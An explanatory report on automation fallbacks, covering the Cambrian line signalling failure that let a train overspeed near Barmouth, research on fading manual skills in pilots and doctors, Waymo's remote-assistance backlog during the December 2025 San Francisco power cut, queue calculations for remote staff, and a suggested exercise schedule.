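Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, equipment on a train sent a request for a section of track that it had already released. The radio block centre restarted itself, as it was designed to do after such a conflict. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. This time GEST did not send the temporary limits. Part of its software, the "Operation thread", had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry.

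The same thread also updated the signallers' screen. It sent only changes, so after it stopped, the screen kept showing the limits from before the restart, with green flags indicating that they were in force. Alarms monitored GEST's links to the screen and to the radio block centre, but other parts of the software kept both links active, and nothing monitored the thread itself. GEST's standby server did not take over because the main one still appeared to be working.

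The signallers followed their procedure, which required them to compare the screen with a printed list of the limits and, if the two matched, click a button to let trains run. The software should have disabled the button but did not. Trains resumed at about 11:19 p.m.

Railway standards rank safety functions on four integrity levels, and supervising train speeds required the highest. GEST was designed only to the second level, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied heavily on the signallers' check to make up the difference. But a single fault both stopped the upload and left the old limits on the screen, so the signallers' comparison could not detect it.

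There were two other clues. An error message appeared on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The green flags reappeared all at once instead of one by one as usual, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for this.

Trains started running at 7:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02, the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver then reported that the information on his display was wrong.

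### The checks that could have caught it

On a conventional British line, a driver approaching a temporary speed limit sees warning signs, and a magnet between the rails sets off an alarm in the cab. Neither depends on a computer reloading its memory. The Cambrian line had no such signs because the cab display was meant to replace them. If there had been signs, the first driver would probably have seen that the display was wrong before reaching the crossing.

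An older check still required drivers to read a weekly notice of the temporary limits and report any missing from their displays. Three drivers did not report the discrepancy, and a fourth reported it only after passing through the restriction. RAIB observed that reliance on the display may override what staff remember from the notices. It made no recommendation about the drivers because the system was supposed to be safe without their help, but it reminded them to report inconsistencies promptly.

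Checking what the radio block centre was sending would have found the fault before any passenger train ran. After the incident, the control centre required staff to enter every limit by hand after a restart and verify it with a test train. It later replaced these steps with a second restart and a check of a separate data log. Maintenance staff now also verify each day that trains are receiving the limits.

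Network Rail, which owns the line, could also have protected the limits by making them permanent, which would have put them in the memory that survived a restart. Some had been in place since 2014, although temporary limits should not normally last more than six months. Network Rail had kept them temporary because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings.

Nobody had written down that the signallers' screen needed a separate data path, and the engineers in Spain who wrote the software probably did not know. Much of the safety case came from a French high-speed line that was still in development. The French project later removed the weakness on its own line by moving temporary limits into permanent memory, but the Cambrian system did not get this change. Ansaldo said it had not considered the change necessary because the signallers checked the screen.

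### Recovery and recommendations

Restarting the system did not bring the limits back, and the technician contacted Ansaldo's support engineer at about 11:51 a.m. By then, staff were running trains with spoken and written instructions. This fallback kept the service running once somebody had noticed the failure. The engineer eventually had the technician delete the stored data and re-enter every limit. A test train confirmed the limits, and normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m.

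The deletion and restarts also destroyed the evidence that would have confirmed the cause, because nobody had specified which records to save first. A recovery procedure should specify those records.

RAIB made five recommendations:

1. Network Rail should set mandatory procedures for its own role in buying and checking safety-critical software.
2. Hitachi STS, which had taken over Ansaldo, should review how it designs and validates such software.
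3. Network Rail should improve how it collects lessons from software failures and shares them.
4. Network Rail and Hitachi should make sure that staff on the Cambrian lines save useful data after a failure.
5. Hitachi should provide a technical fix that meets the highest integrity level after a restart, without relying on procedures.

The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported the second as implemented in a letter of December 2020 (ORR, 2020) and the fourth in May 2021 (ORR, 2021). Writing for the regulator, Stewart closed the first (Stewart, 2023) and, more than six years after the incident, the third and fifth (Stewart, 2024). An operator that discovers a fault like this should expect to run on temporary procedures for a long time.

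### Which manual skills fade

A fallback that hands a task back to people works only if they can still do it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation, sometimes steering by hand while following guidance from the flight computer, and sometimes using only the basic instruments. The researchers graded their flying, counting significant deviations from speed, altitude or course, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

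The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating the mental picture needed for these tasks was "flat-out intellectual work".

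Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that actively following the flight helps preserve the skills, but the study cannot prove it, because pilots with weaker skills may find it harder to stay engaged. The sample was also small, and there was no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown without automation for years.

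Manual control skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach in a simulator and found that those with less recent practice, particularly on long-haul fleets, flew less precisely. The two studies are compatible if manual skills start at a high level and stay usable for longer as they decline. Operators still should not assume that someone who once learned to fly, steer or dock by hand can still do it.

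Newer evidence on AI aids comes mainly from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

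That is a large drop in a short time, but the study did not assign patients at random, and workloads or the mix of patients may have changed. The study also can't show whether people lost the skill itself or the habit of searching carefully. The immediate effect for a transport operator would be similar, since either loss could make a person miss a hazard when the aid is unavailable.

Practice should therefore cover the thinking as well as the handling. A pilot can work out when to begin descending before looking at the computer's answer. A ship's officer can fix the position by radar and compass bearings, then compare it with GPS. A control-room supervisor can predict what a vehicle will do at the next junction. These exercises take a few minutes and check the automation while it keeps running. Full manual operation needs separate practice, in a simulator or in easy conditions, because these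 exercises don't train handling skills.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had adopted these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog.

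Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also noted that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Some press and official accounts mistakenly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

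The cars coped with the first dark signals, from about noon. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to their depot because its own facilities were losing power too. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describes how stopped Waymo cars delayed or obstructed emergency services and public transport. One car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a third was in the way at the substation. Stopped cars also held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

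The city received 42 separate reports involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension stopped new trips but did not immediately clear Waymo's vehicles from the streets.

Waymo and the city measured different things. Waymo counted stops but did not publish their lengths or locations. The city counted harm that somebody had time to report, and acknowledged that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Most of that day's emergency calls were unrelated to autonomous vehicles. Even so, a 40-minute ambulance delay is serious, however rare such delays were, and Waymo's high success rate at crossing dark signals does not make it less serious.

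An earlier emergency had also shown that the hotline could fail. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response.

### The role of remote staff

Waymo's remote assistants advise the cars and do not normally drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That may be ample on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same time, but in a power cut many cars request help with the same problem within minutes.

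Outsiders cannot easily judge whether such staffing is adequate. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how often people intervened remotely, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

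Some cars had to be retrieved in person. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own roadside teams or tow trucks and two by first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a car. Fire crews are a poor fallback for a robotaxi company because a disaster that strands its cars will probably also keep them busy.

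Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to tell cars that a whole area has lost power, so that they send fewer of them. It also says it has improved staffing for major incidents. Reducing requests is probably more useful than adding a few assistants, but it removes a human check at junctions where the traffic lights are out. Before making such a change, a company should count how often its assistants have told a car not to proceed.

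The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. Its fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing. Since July 2026, a California law has required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That should shorten phone waits, but the person who answers must also be able to get the car moved.

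### Working out the length of the queue

An operator can estimate its capacity from three numbers: the vehicles that need help at once (N), the minutes each case takes (m) and the staff on duty (s). The time to clear them all is approximately

N × m / s

Suppose a company has ten remote assistants, each case takes two minutes, and a power cut causes 60 cars to send help requests at once. The assistants take the first ten cases immediately. The last cars wait ten minutes for an assistant, and all 60 cases are finished after 12 minutes.

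The queue becomes much worse if requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Ten assistants who take two minutes a case can handle five requests a minute. If eight arrive every minute, the queue grows by three a minute, and after half an hour 90 cars are waiting. The last column below is based on a steady eight requests a minute and no queue at the start.

| Staff | Minutes per case | Wait for the last of 60 cars | Cars waiting after 30 minutes of new requests |
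|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 minutes | 90 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 minutes | 165 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 minutes | Few or none |
| 20 | 4 | 8 minutes | 90 |

If the same company normally gets one request a minute, its ten assistants can handle five times that many, and a manager looking at the averages might reasonably think the centre is overstaffed. The table also shows why an operator should time cases during an emergency exercise. Unfamiliar scenes and poor connections can easily double the time per case, which has the same effect as halving the staff.

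Real requests arrive in bunches, so staff need spare capacity beyond the minimum. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars do not reach more junctions and send more requests, but by then much of the fleet is stuck.

The same calculation applies to cars that somebody has to fetch. If 62 cars need fetching, ten crews are available and each job takes 45 minutes, the crews need seven rounds and finish after five and a quarter hours. The company should send crews first to cars blocking emergency routes, so it needs to know where those routes are.

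### An exercise schedule

Exercises should test each part of the fallback often enough that staff changes, software updates and fleet growth do not make the last result out of date. The intervals below are a starting point and do not come from a standard.

| When | Exercise | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Do one task without the aid while the automation keeps running, such as fixing a ship's position by radar | The difference between the person's answer and the automation's |
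| Every month | Call the emergency hotline without warning, including at night | Time to reach someone who can act |
| Every three months | Simulate a failure with no fault message, then hand over to manual operation | Time to notice, time to take over and mistakes made |
| Twice a year | Replay the busiest hour's requests at several times the normal rate, on a test system | Longest wait and minutes per case |
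| Every year | Rehearse with emergency services and suppliers, with the usual power or phone network unavailable | Time to clear a blocked route and restore service |
| After a major update or fleet expansion | Repeat the exercises that the change could affect | Any result worse than last time |

Live exercises should take place at quiet times, with someone in charge who can end them at once. Staff also need to practise returning to automatic operation, since the Cambrian failure began when a system came back into service without its data.

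Several signs suggest that a fallback exists only on paper:

- Nobody can say when staff last used it or how long it took them.
- The plan gives a number of staff but no number of cases they can handle.
- The same people have another urgent job in the emergency, or belong to another organisation that has not agreed to help.
- The procedure depends on the screen, power supply or phone line that the failure would disable.
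- Nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop the service.
- An earlier incident or exercise exposed a weakness, and the plan has not changed since.
- Every exercise succeeds, usually because staff know the date and the fault in advance.
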